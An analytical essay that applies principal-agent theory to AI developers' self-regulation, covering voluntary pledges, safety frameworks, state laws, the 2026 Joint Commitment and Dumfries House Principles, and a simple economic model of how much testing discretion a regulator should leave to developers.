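# Principal-agent problems when AI developers regulate themselves

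## Principals, agents and self-regulation

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf, but the agent has its own interests and knows things the principal does not. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s for insurance, employment and company management. Political scientists applied it to legislatures that delegate to government agencies, and to states that delegate to international organisations. The theory is also relevant to self-regulation, in which firms write, apply or enforce the rules for their own conduct. A government that leaves the rules to an industry resembles a principal relying on an agent. In the United States, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (developers) have worked largely under self-regulation since 2023.

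### A patient and a surgeon

A surgeon who recommends an operation wants the patient to get well at the least risk, as the patient does, but may also earn more by operating than by waiting. This becomes a problem when the agent, here the surgeon, both has different interests and knows more. If their interests coincided completely, the patient's ignorance would do no harm, because the surgeon would choose what a well-informed patient would have chosen. The difference in interests would do little harm if the patient knew as much as the surgeon, because the patient would turn down an operation that served only the surgeon. Arrow (1984) points out in *The Economics of Agency* that patients go to physicians precisely for their superior knowledge, and for that reason cannot check how diligent the physician has been.

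Childbirth offers an unusually good test because both conditions vary between deliveries. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) used birth records from California and Texas to compare physician mothers with other highly educated mothers. American obstetricians who charge by the procedure usually earn more from a caesarean section than from a vaginal birth. Medicare, a public insurer, paid them an average of $2,295 for a caesarean and $1,926 for a vaginal birth. But about 15 percent of Californian births take place in hospitals that a health insurer owns and runs. Nearly all doctors in these hospitals are salaried and the insurer bears the cost of surgery, so the financial incentive favours vaginal birth.

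Mothers without medical training had more caesareans in hospitals that gained financially from the operation than in hospitals that did not, while physician-mothers had the same risk-adjusted rate in both. Overall, physician-mothers were 7 to 9 percent less likely than other mothers to have a caesarean, and they and their babies had fewer health problems. Differences in the mothers' hospitals and doctors could explain only about a fifth of the gap in caesarean rates.

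Knowledge does not always help as much. Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, also compared physicians with other patients, on how closely their care followed guidelines about which treatments are worth having. The physicians did only slightly better, and not on every measure. The two findings are compatible. Knowledge seems to protect a patient when the doctor's fee depends on a single recommendation that the patient can question, while much ordinary care may go wrong for reasons that have little to do with what the patient knows. A government that hopes to solve its principal-agent problem with an industry through disclosure alone should take the weaker result seriously.

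### Hidden action and hidden type

Hidden action means that the principal cannot see what the agent does. The usual example is effort. Arrow adds that the outcome must depend partly on chance, since otherwise the patient could work out the surgeon's effort from the result. In practice a careful surgeon loses some patients and a careless one often gets away with it. More effort only improves the odds. If x stands for the outcome, then for every level k that one might set as a standard,

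P(x > k | high effort) ≥ P(x > k | low effort).

The principal sees the outcome of the agent's work but has to guess how much effort went into it. The agent can therefore do less work than the principal wants, which political scientists call shirking, or shift the work towards its own preferences, which they call slippage.

Hidden type means that the principal cannot see what sort of agent it has. A surgeon's skill, for example, is more or less fixed before the patient arrives, and a clumsy surgeon may be trying as hard as a skilled one. In 2013 John Birkmeyer and colleagues measured how much skill matters. Twenty American surgeons each submitted a video of one typical gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation, and at least ten fellow surgeons rated each video, according to *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology*, a review of surgical training. The team compared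 the ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients. Another review, *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, reports that the lowest-rated surgeons had complications in 14.5 percent of cases and deaths in 0.26 percent, compared with 5.2 percent and 0.05 percent for the highest-rated.

Patients do not see such ratings, and they learn little from how an operation turns out. If a surgeon is equally likely to come from the top group or the bottom one, a complication raises the probability that the surgeon belongs to the bottom group from 50 to about 74 percent, while an operation without complications lowers it only to about 47 percent. Most operations by the worst surgeons go well, so a single good result is weak evidence of a good surgeon. Similarly, if accidents are rare even among careless companies, the fact that a company's products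 have not yet caused one is weak evidence that the company is careful.

Arrow's term, hidden information, is broader than hidden type. It covers anything relevant that the agent has observed and the principal has not, such as how much a state-owned factory could produce if the planners asked for more. Insurance is the classic case of hidden type. The insurer is the principal, and the customer, who knows more about the risk, is the agent. If insurers charge everyone the same price, people who are likely to die young buy more life insurance and healthier people buy less. Insurers can respond by offering a choice of contracts, including a cheaper one for customers who agree to bear more of any loss themselves. Low-risk customers tend to choose the cheaper contract, which separates them from high-risk customers without the insurer having to examine anyone.

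Company shareholders face both difficulties. They cannot follow their managers' decisions in detail, and they cannot be sure of a chief executive's ability when they appoint one. Arrow used the terms even more broadly, treating society as the principal and a polluter as its agent. Political scientists tend to define them more strictly. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues require that a principal has granted the agent its authority and can take it back.

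### From company policy to public law

Economic theory would suggest paying surgeons by results, but patients rarely do. Arrow noted that a physician's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers. Malpractice suits penalize the worst cases. Otherwise, society relies on a code of ethics that physicians learn in training, reinforced by professional discipline and reputation. This leaves much of the regulation of physicians to the profession itself.

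Governments let other industries write their own rules for similar reasons. Firms know their own technology, and they can change a rule faster and more cheaply than a legislature can. President Donald Trump made the point about AI in September 2026, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the lack of knowledge that makes self-regulation attractive to a government is also one of the two conditions of an agency problem.

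Forms of self-regulation differ in how much of the rule-making and enforcement lies outside the firm. In the loosest form, a firm sets its own policy. For example, a manufacturer may audit its plants for breaches of environmental rules on a schedule that it sets and can cancel. The US Environmental Protection Agency encourages such audits by reducing the penalty for violations that a company itself finds, discloses and corrects.

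In a joint pledge, several firms make the same promises. Outsiders can then compare the firms, but nobody gains the power to punish one that backs out. The Australian Cold Chain Guidelines, which recommend practices for keeping chilled and frozen food safe at each step from the manufacturer to the consumer, come close to this form. The Australian Treasury's *Types of self-regulation in consumer markets in Australia* places the guidelines alongside information campaigns, at the lower end of its scale.

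An industry body goes further, because it can make rules for its members and discipline them. American securities brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. Compulsory membership matters because companies can avoid a voluntary body's rules by staying out, as they can with the Direct Selling Association, which covers companies that sell through personal contact.

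Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a tighter arrangement in which each company would write its own rules, the government would ratify them, and breaking them would then be an offence. Braithwaite pointed to partial versions that already existed in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals. A large American airline, for instance, draws up its own maintenance programme, which it must follow once the aviation regulator approves it.

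Under public regulation, the state writes and enforces the rules. A company that wants to sell a new pacemaker in the United States must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective, and the agency can later withdraw its approval.

The published record is a poor guide to how well the looser forms of self-regulation work. The OECD's 2015 policy paper *Industry Self Regulation* drew on 23 case studies in fields such as advertising, financial services and toys. Most of them had no independent evaluation, and the collection left out areas where self-regulation had not been effective. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated six ways of governing AI, including the FDA's regime for medical devices that contain AI, the European Union's AI Act and developers' voluntary commitments. Rost rated the FDA regime's accountability as strong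 and judged the voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six, but described them as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. Rost stresses that these are one analyst's ratings.

AI developers began at the loose end of the scale, and some American states have since moved them towards the middle. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, jointly pledged at the White House to have their models tested before release, among other promises. Anthropic published the first safety framework, a developer's own written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. A California law, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish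 theirs and lets the state fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework. This is close to Braithwaite's proposal, except that no official has to approve the framework. A related New York law, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Developers have also continued to make joint pledges. Six companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026, with no enforcement mechanism announced, and several developers had agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles in Britain by early December. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it was unclear whether the British principles are binding.

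### Four tools of control

A principal has four main tools for keeping an agent to its task. Screening takes place before the agent receives any authority and deals with hidden type. A medical board screens candidates for a licence by examining them and rejecting some. Monitoring deals with hidden action. The principal can inspect the agent's work, require reports, hire an auditor or make it safe for insiders to speak up. A hospital monitors its surgeons by reviewing their complication records, but because complications depend partly on chance, it needs many cases before it can judge any one surgeon with much confidence.

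Sanctions are penalties for the breaches that monitoring uncovers, ranging from a fine to the loss of the licence. They need not be financial. Arrow thought that economists' models focused on money and left out a wide range of social rewards and punishments, including those to reputation. Any sanction depends on somebody discovering the breach, and a regulator that discovers one but has no penalty to impose can do little more than publicise it.

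Institutional checks give another party the power to review or block what the agent decides, as when a hospital requires a second surgeon to agree before a risky operation. They are useful when the principal lacks the knowledge to judge the decision, provided that the second surgeon does not depend on the first for work. A principal can also place checks on supervisors. If a regulator grows too close to the industry it oversees, a court or legislative committee with the power to review its decisions may still correct them.

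## Whether a voluntary commitment is a delegation, and from whom

A medical board can screen, monitor and punish surgeons because it grants their licences and can withdraw them. AI developers need no licence to train a model, so when one promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, it is not obvious that the government has delegated anything or that the developer is anyone's agent. Both questions depend on what counts as a principal.

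### Two definitions of a principal

Hawkins and colleagues use the strict definition of delegation, a conditional grant of authority that empowers the agent to act on the principal's behalf. The grant must be limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to revoke it. The parties need not write down their agreement or even acknowledge it. But the power to end a relationship is not enough to make someone a principal. Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but this does not make it the president's principal, because it did not grant the office. If Congress authorises the president to design environmental regulations and can take that authority back when it dislikes the results, it is the president's principal for that task.

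The broad definition counts anyone who can change the agent's payoffs as a principal. Hawkins and colleagues cite the economists Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, who in 1997 extended the idea to all situations of influence. By that definition, a legislator has voters, party officials and campaign donors as principals at once. Arrow uses a similarly broad definition when he treats society as the principal of a polluter.

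Hawkins and colleagues object that almost any interaction would then count as a principal-agent relationship, usually in both directions. Two petrol stations on the same road can each cut into the other's profits by lowering prices, so each would be the other's principal. A theory that covers so much makes few predictions that evidence could refute. They accept that donors and newspapers matter, but treat them as third parties who may lobby the principal or try to influence the agent directly.

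The objection seems right about the word "principal", though it does not show that models of influence are useless. Calling someone a principal suggests that they can take the job away from the agent. A newspaper that embarrasses a legislator has influence but cannot remove the legislator from office, and a theory that groups the newspaper with the voters will tend to overrate what the newspaper can do.

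### Accounting standards and safety frameworks

American accounting standards meet the strict definition at every step. They determine how a company reports its profits, debts and other figures to investors. After the stock market crash of 1929, which critics blamed partly on deceptive accounts, Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1934 that required companies with publicly traded securities to file regular financial statements. The same laws created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to specify and enforce the details. In 1938 the SEC began to leave the writing of accounting standards to a private body, which was controversial at the time (Mattli and Büthe, 2005, *Global Private Governance*). Since 1973 that body has been the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The SEC kept oversight and the final say.

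Congress granted authority to the SEC, the SEC granted part of it to a private board, FASB, and each can take back what it gave. FASB's standards bind American companies only because of the authority Congress gave the SEC, and without it they would be one organisation's recommendations. The broad definition counts the SEC as a principal, but it also counts the companies that lobby FASB, the investors who read the accounts and the auditors who check them, so it does not distinguish the one party that can overrule the board.

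A safety framework that a developer writes unasked is very different from FASB's accounting standards. When Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, no official had authorised it to decide how to test its own models. It already had that freedom, as companies do wherever no law restricts them. A government could end the freedom by legislating, but did not grant it. The framework also governs only the company that wrote it, whereas FASB writes rules for other companies.

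Under the strict definition, the developer's own board of directors is a principal, because it authorises managers to run the business and can dismiss them. A framework that the board adopts may therefore help it control those managers. Under the broad definition, the principals also include the government, customers, competitors, journalists and anyone else whose reaction the developer takes into account.

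A government's silence is weak evidence that it has delegated authority to an industry. Hawkins and colleagues accept implicit contracts, and Mattli and Büthe allow that a government may grant authority implicitly. A defender of the agency model might therefore argue that a government that knows of a danger, could regulate it and decides to wait has in some sense entrusted the matter to the industry. But by this reasoning every activity that the law leaves alone would be a delegation, including a baker's choice of recipe. The case for delegation would be stronger if the government had said what it wanted, the companies had agreed, and the government had refrained from regulating in return. State laws that require a framework and penalise departures from it, as California's does, come closer still, because the state assigns the developer a task.

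### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The federal government and the developers made an exchange of this kind in late September 2026, after a White House meeting. Duball lists the companies that signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX instead of xAI; Elon Musk founded both. President Trump also signed, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

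Each company promised internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It also promised to give the responsible staff enough power to keep models from hacking into computer systems, to let outsiders evaluate its work, and to have an independent board committee review reports on the controls. These promises had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. By the end of December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

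As of early December the government does not appear to have named a formal overseer. Duball, LaCasse and Stan do not identify any official or agency responsible for checking compliance. The nearest candidate is the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump did not say at the time what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's scientific advisers, with "model control and accountability" among the topics.

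The task force has acted like a supervisor in some respects. It negotiated the deadlines and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But if the 120 days run from the adoption of the charter, they end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline. Auditors chosen by the companies and committees of the companies' boards do the routine checking.

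Press accounts differ on whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse says they are, while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord itself "nonbinding". Semafor's description is more accurate. Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary, LaCasse adds that nobody knows what repercussions a company would face for missing a deadline, and Trump himself called the agreement "morally binding".

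On the strict definition, the Joint Commitment is not a delegation, because the companies were already free to do everything they promised. If Trump withdrew from the agreement, they would lose no authority, whereas FASB's standards would lose their legal force if the SEC withdrew its backing. The White House also had little authority to delegate. An executive order of June 2026 had invited developers to give security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but it gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Congress claimed authority over accounting by statute before anyone delegated it, but on AI, Duball describes a Congress at an impasse and a president who opposes legislation.

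The companies did receive restraint from the government. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and continued to oppose a federal law, though the agreement leaves room for one later. Because the government can withdraw its restraint, the agreement looks more like a revocable grant than Anthropic's 2023 framework did. But a president cannot pass a law alone, and a threat to legislate that depends on a divided Congress is much weaker than the SEC's power to overrule an accounting board. The arrangement therefore seems closer to a bargain than a delegation.

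The Joint Commitment could become a delegation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. If Congress gave an agency authority over developers' safety controls, and the agency then accepted standards the companies had written, the arrangement would resemble the one for accounting.

The broad definition makes the government a principal, because a president can help or hurt these companies. It also makes Nvidia a principal of the AI developers that buy its chips, although Nvidia signed the same promises. The developers would in turn be principals of the government, since they can affect its fortunes through investment and jobs. Hawkins and colleagues had this difficulty in mind.

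### The Dumfries House Principles

The British pledge involves even less authority. King Charles III invited AI executives and others to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private policy discussions, then led confidential talks on a text and published ten principles on 4 December. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the foundation's announcement, lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors.

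It is unclear whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, calls several companies signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the principles carry no list of signatories, and the foundation refers only to people who contributed. A developer that later ignored the principles could say that it had welcomed them but never promised to follow them.

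Much of the content would be hard to breach. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists headings such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI must serve human beings and the environment". The practical implications under these headings are more definite. People should be able to appeal to a human when AI takes part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security, and children need particular protection from manipulation. Still, Thesis9 found no body that checks whether companies comply and no penalty for those that do not. The foundation states that it did not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system".

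Nobody here fits the strict definition of a principal. The foundation has no authority over AI companies, and the king can convene executives but cannot forbid them to release a model. The British government could legislate, but it did not issue the principles. Even on the broad definition, the king and the foundation are weak principals, since they can affect little more than a company's reputation. Thesis9 thinks the text is valuable for what others may do with it. Campaigners and journalists can quote it when a company that welcomed the principles builds something that contradicts them. In the terms of Hawkins and colleagues, the principles give third parties a little more influence.

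### Several principals at once

A developer has other principals even if the government is not one of them. Mattli and Büthe argue that delegating to a private body differs from delegating to a public agency mainly because the private body nearly always has owners, members or funders before any government gives it a task. It then answers to at least two principals, one public and one private.

Older work treated multiple principals as a problem of free riding. A principal who pays for monitoring shares the benefits with the others, so each monitors too little and the agent can work less hard. Mattli and Büthe add that the agent may also be biased, however hard it works. For example, if a regulator wants to balance the interests of companies and investors but leaves the rules to a body that the companies fund, that body will tend to consistently favour the companies. They call this "dissent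 shirking"; Hawkins and colleagues would call it slippage.

How far the agent drifts depends on which principal has the tighter hold. A simple formula captures the idea, though Mattli and Büthe do not write it this way. Let P be the policy that the public principal wants, S the policy that the private principal wants, and w a number between 0 and 1 that measures the private principal's share of the total hold on the agent. The agent then chooses

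x = (1 − w)P + wS.

Suppose a government wants developers to test each new model for 60 days before release, while investors prefer 10. If investors have four-fifths of the influence over a developer (w = 0.8), the developer tests for 20 days. If the government's share rises to half, the developer tests for 35 days.

Mattli and Büthe argue that a principal's influence over an agent depends on how much the agent needs the principal's money and expertise. An agent that relies on a principal for its budget will take that principal's wishes seriously, and an agent that cannot do its job without a principal's specialists must keep them willing to help. The International Accounting Standards Board, which began work in 2001 with FASB as its model, is funded privately, by the accounting profession and by companies that prepare financial statements. It is much less clear who its public principal is.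 The theory therefore predicts that the board will favour the preparers.

Mattli and Büthe acknowledge limits to this prediction. Industries can capture public agencies too. If the private funders happen to represent everyone with a stake, there is no bias. Professional norms can also outweigh old loyalties, as when senior partners in corporate law firms become independent judges.

A developer depends on investors for the capital to train models and on customers for revenue. Shareholders are principals in the strict sense because they appoint managers through the board and can replace them. Customers are not, but they can leave, and a developer that loses them soon has trouble with its investors too. The federal government does not supply the main budget or, by Trump's own account of how hard the models are to inspect, much of the expertise. Its hold over developers is weak on Mattli and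 Büthe's two measures.

Investors can have a reason to want precautions, because shareholders bear the cost when a company loses a lawsuit. Duball reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus for selling shares to the public, warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products. OpenAI faces a class action over a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But shareholders have much less reason to prevent harm for which nobody can make the company pay. When the Joint Commitment appeared, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that competition drives unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the American public. Liability moves S closer to P without increasing the government's own hold.

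Staff are harder to place because they are the company's agents, not its principals, and cannot dismiss its managers, yet a developer could not train or test anything without their expertise. That expertise probably gives them considerable influence when they act together. But Duball, citing *The New York Times*, reports that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models some months before the Hugging Face hack. Although this is only one episode, and possibly only some employees were worried, it suggests that a company's dependence on its specialists as a group gives little power to the few who raise an objection.

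Public opinion can give the government more leverage for a while. Mattli and Büthe describe swings in the United States between periods of confidence in business, such as the 1920s and the 1980s, and periods when the public hardly accepted self-regulation. They expect a private agent that values its freedom to reform its procedures when public opinion turns against self-regulation, before anyone forces it to. The Joint Commitment fits this well. It followed a series of AI security incidents, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented it to reporters as "a start". But Mattli and Büthe expect far-reaching change only when public principals translate public opinion into specific incentives. The December deadlines are specific, but there is no known penalty for missing them.

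### Agency problems without a grant of authority

Part of the agency model applies even where nobody granted any authority. Its two basic conditions still hold when a government relies on a developer's promise, because the government has different interests from the developer and knows less about the developer's AI models. Hidden action remains a problem, since officials cannot easily see how thoroughly a company tested a model before release. Hidden type is also a problem, because careful and careless companies can sign the same pledge.

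The comparison with accounting fails when it comes to taking authority back. A private accounting board that strays too far risks losing its role, and the SEC can act without a new law. A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment keeps its freedom to train and sell models unless a legislature acts or some existing law happens to apply. An analyst who calls the government a principal in both cases without noting this difference will expect more obedience from developers than the government can secure.

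Misconduct is also hard to define under a voluntary commitment. Agency slack is independent action that the principal does not want, so identifying it requires knowing what the principal wants. Congress wrote the SEC's duties into law, whereas companies making a voluntary commitment helped choose the goal and may have promised only what they already intended to do. A developer could keep every promise in the Joint Commitment and still take risks that the public would reject if it understood them.

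Even with these limits, the argument about multiple principals yields a testable prediction. If investors and customers have the stronger influence over developers, developers should be quick to keep promises that also serve the business, such as stopping their models from hacking into other people's systems, since such hacking invites lawsuits. They should be slower to keep promises that mainly benefit outsiders, such as letting an auditor delay a profitable release. If developers kept both kinds equally well without a new law or the prospect of a penalty, that would count against Mattli and Büthe's account, or would suggest that professional norms inside the companies outweigh financial pressure.

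## How much discretion a regulator should leave to developers

A government with full legal authority over AI would still have to decide how much to leave to developers. It could prescribe every safety test, or set a goal and let developers work out how to reach it. In a simple economic model of this choice, the answer depends on how far the developer's interests differ from the regulator's and on how much better the developer knows what to do.

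### Why governments delegate

Mattli and Büthe ask why governments in particular find private agents attractive, setting aside the wish to save work, which leads almost every employer to delegate. The most obvious reason is expertise, which companies already have and a regulator might take years to build.

Keeping such knowledge current also costs a company less than it costs an agency, because the company can use its specialists to improve its products as well as to regulate itself. An engineer at a developer who discovers how users get round a model's safeguards can help fix the next version, while an official with the same skill can only use it to write rules or carry out inspections.

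The remaining reason to delegate is to avoid blame. When a private body makes the rules, voters associate those rules less with the politicians who delegated the job. Politicians get less credit if the rules work and less blame if they fail, so delegation appeals to them if it reduces the blame more than the credit. The public gains nothing from this, and a government that delegates mainly to avoid blame would also have a reason to supervise loosely afterwards, because close supervision would make it responsible again.

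When a government delegates rule-writing because it lacks expertise, Mattli and Büthe expect it to be poor at noticing and correcting bad rules too. Public consultation may not help much if nearly everyone who understands the subject works for the industry.

### Discretion and autonomy

A principal grants discretion on purpose by setting a goal without dictating the steps. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an officer who orders a lieutenant to "take that hill", which leaves the tactics open, instead of ordering a frontal assault at noon. Autonomy is the room for independent action that the agent still has once all the principal's controls are in place. No principal can remove it completely, because control is never perfect.

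An agent can have a lot of discretion and little autonomy, or the reverse. The United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq could largely choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results, so Hawkins and colleagues conclude that they had little autonomy. The Joint Commitment's instruction to hire an external auditor is fairly specific, which limits the companies' discretion, but they keep a great deal of autonomy because there is no known penalty for ignoring it.

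A regulator that worries about giving developers too much freedom can write more detailed rules, or it can keep the rules broad and check the results more closely. Detailed rules that nobody enforces may constrain a developer less than a broad goal that an inspector enforces strictly.

### A model of delegation

The standard economic model goes back to Bengt Holmström (1984). Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek (2008) and Alexander Frankel (2014) developed it further. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) summarises the usual advice from this work, which is to restrict the agent's choices partly and leave enough flexibility to use what the agent knows.

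In a simple model, the right policy is a number r, equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Only the firm sees r. The regulator wants the policy x to equal r, but the firm wants x to exceed r by a fixed amount b, its bias. The regulator's loss is the squared distance (x − r)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

The number could stand for how long a developer tests a new AI model before release. If −1 means 90 days of testing and 1 means 10 days, each unit equals 40 days and a higher number means less caution. A developer with b = 0.3 wants to test every model for 12 days less than it should, and one with b = 0.7 wants to test for 28 days less.

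The regulator could ignore the firm's knowledge and require x = 0 (50 days) for every model. The average loss from this fixed rule is the average of r², which is 1/3. If the regulator gives the firm full discretion, the firm always chooses r + b and the loss is always b². Full discretion is better than the fixed rule when b is below about 0.58.

A third option is to let the firm choose any policy up to a cap. The best cap is 1 − b. The firm runs into it when r is above 1 − 2b, which happens in a share b of cases. In those cases the cap misses the right policy by anything from −b to b, with all values equally likely, and the average squared miss is b²/3. In the other cases the firm is free and the loss is b², as before. The average loss is therefore

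(1 − b)b² + b(b²/3) = b² − (2/3)b³.

| Firm's bias | Fixed rule | Full discretion | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.072 (cap at 0.7) |
| b = 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.490 | 0.261 (cap at 0.3) |

With the smaller bias, the cap amounts to a minimum of 22 days of testing. It affects only the AI models that need less than 34 days, and the regulator could have done nearly as well by trusting the developer completely.

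With the larger bias, full discretion is worse than the fixed rule, so a regulator choosing between only those two would not delegate. With the cap, the developer must test for at least 38 days, and it does only that minimum in 70 percent of cases. Delegating with the cap is still better than requiring 50 days for everything, because the developer tests for longer when a model needs more than 66 days. The best cap falls to 0 and becomes the same as the fixed rule only when b reaches 1.

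Under the squared loss, a needless month of testing is as bad as a missing month. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, the missing month is probably much worse, so the regulator should set a lower cap, which means a longer minimum testing period.

### What the firm and the regulator do not know

In the delegation model, the firm knows the right policy exactly, but AI developers often do not. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine in 2025. Claude lost money, so the company tried again some months later with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of *The Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial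 and the AI models are now old, but the company's own trial was a poor guide to how the system would perform elsewhere.

To account for such ignorance, suppose the firm chooses its best estimate of r plus b, and its estimates have an average squared error of v. The average loss under full discretion is then b² + v. If the firm's tests remove half of the original uncertainty, v is 1/6, and with b = 0.3 the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.257. That is still less than the fixed rule's 0.333, but most of the advantage of delegating is gone. A firm that knew no more than the regulator would do worse than the fixed rule, because it would add its bias and contribute no knowledge.

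The case for leaving discretion to developers weakens most where the risks are newest. A developer probably knows far more than any official about how its models behave in ordinary use, but it may also be guessing about a danger that nobody has yet observed.

In this model, a regulator that is wrong about the firm's bias, b, can still set a useful cap if it has a rough idea of b. If it sets the cap for a bias of 0.3 and the true bias is 0.7, the loss is 0.307, slightly less than under the fixed rule. If it sets the cap for 0.7 and the true bias is 0.3, the loss is 0.107, which is worse than under full discretion but much better than under the fixed rule. A regulator that cannot tell which bias it faces could set the cap at 0.5. The loss would then be 0.079 if the bias is 0.3 and 0.274 if it is 0.7, close to the best possible in either case.

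But a developer's bias, b, can vary between decisions and over time. A developer that falls behind a competitor may want to release sooner than it did a year earlier. Its bias should also be smaller where a mistake could lead to legal action against it, which is a reason to give it more discretion over how to keep its models from hacking other companies than over whether to delay a profitable release.

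A cap also works only if the regulator can check whether the firm has kept to it. Counting days of testing is easy, but judging what an AI system does is harder. Blattner and colleagues change the standard model so that the regulator sees only a simple description of a complex algorithm. They show that banning algorithms too complex to understand fully is worthwhile only if the regulator's and the firm's interests differ greatly or if simple algorithms perform almost as well.

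A test of the idea on consumer loans used credit data on more than 200,000 borrowers. A lender free to use any model would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made its predictions considerably worse. When the lender could use a complex model but had to satisfy a regulator who saw a general summary of it, the gap fell to 0.9 points. The gap almost disappeared when the summary focused on the variables most closely related to differences between the groups.

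In lending, the regulator did better by asking a narrow question about the harm it feared than by demanding a simple model or a general explanation of it. This result may not carry over easily to the most capable AI models. The lending regulator knew which disparity it was looking for and could measure it, but a regulator of general-purpose models may not know in advance which behaviour to examine.

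The timing of a rule also affects discretion. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish rules about what goes into training, the finished model before anyone uses it, and the results afterwards. The earliest rules are rigid because the regulator writes them before it has seen the model. Rules about results can punish bad luck, because even a careful lender may suffer many defaults in a recession.

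Gillis and colleagues see most promise in the middle stage, when a regulator can run an algorithm on test cases before the lender uses it. This stage barely exists when people make the decisions, because nobody can examine all of a loan officer's future judgements in advance. A regulator could therefore set limits on the finished model and let the developer train it however it likes. But testing a complex model may cost more than counting harms later, and the tests predict little if real use differs from the test conditions.

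Over time, delegation may also change how much the regulator knows, which the model treats as fixed. Officials learn about a technology partly by making decisions about it, so a regulator that leaves those decisions to companies for years may become less able to set a sensible cap. Gardhouse and colleagues think governments already struggle to pay for the deep technical expertise needed to oversee AI agents.

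### Technical standards under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act leaves much of its detail to private bodies. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and these bodies write technical standards that explain how to meet them. EU product law has worked this way since 1985. General-purpose models come under separate rules, with a voluntary code of practice, but a hiring tool that runs on such a model still counts as high-risk.

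Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee they set up in June 2021. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard and specifies which parts of the Act it must cover. Experts on the committee then draft it. If the Commission approves it, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the corresponding requirements.

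This is delegation in the strict sense, and it resembles the SEC's arrangement with FASB. A standard has no such legal effect until the European Commission accepts it, and the Commission can later withdraw its reference to the standard if the European Parliament or a member state objects.

The committee has wide discretion within those limits. In a February 2026 reply to the EU's ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials observe the work. They advise on what the Act means but do not vote or draft. The Commission also said it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard satisfies the law.

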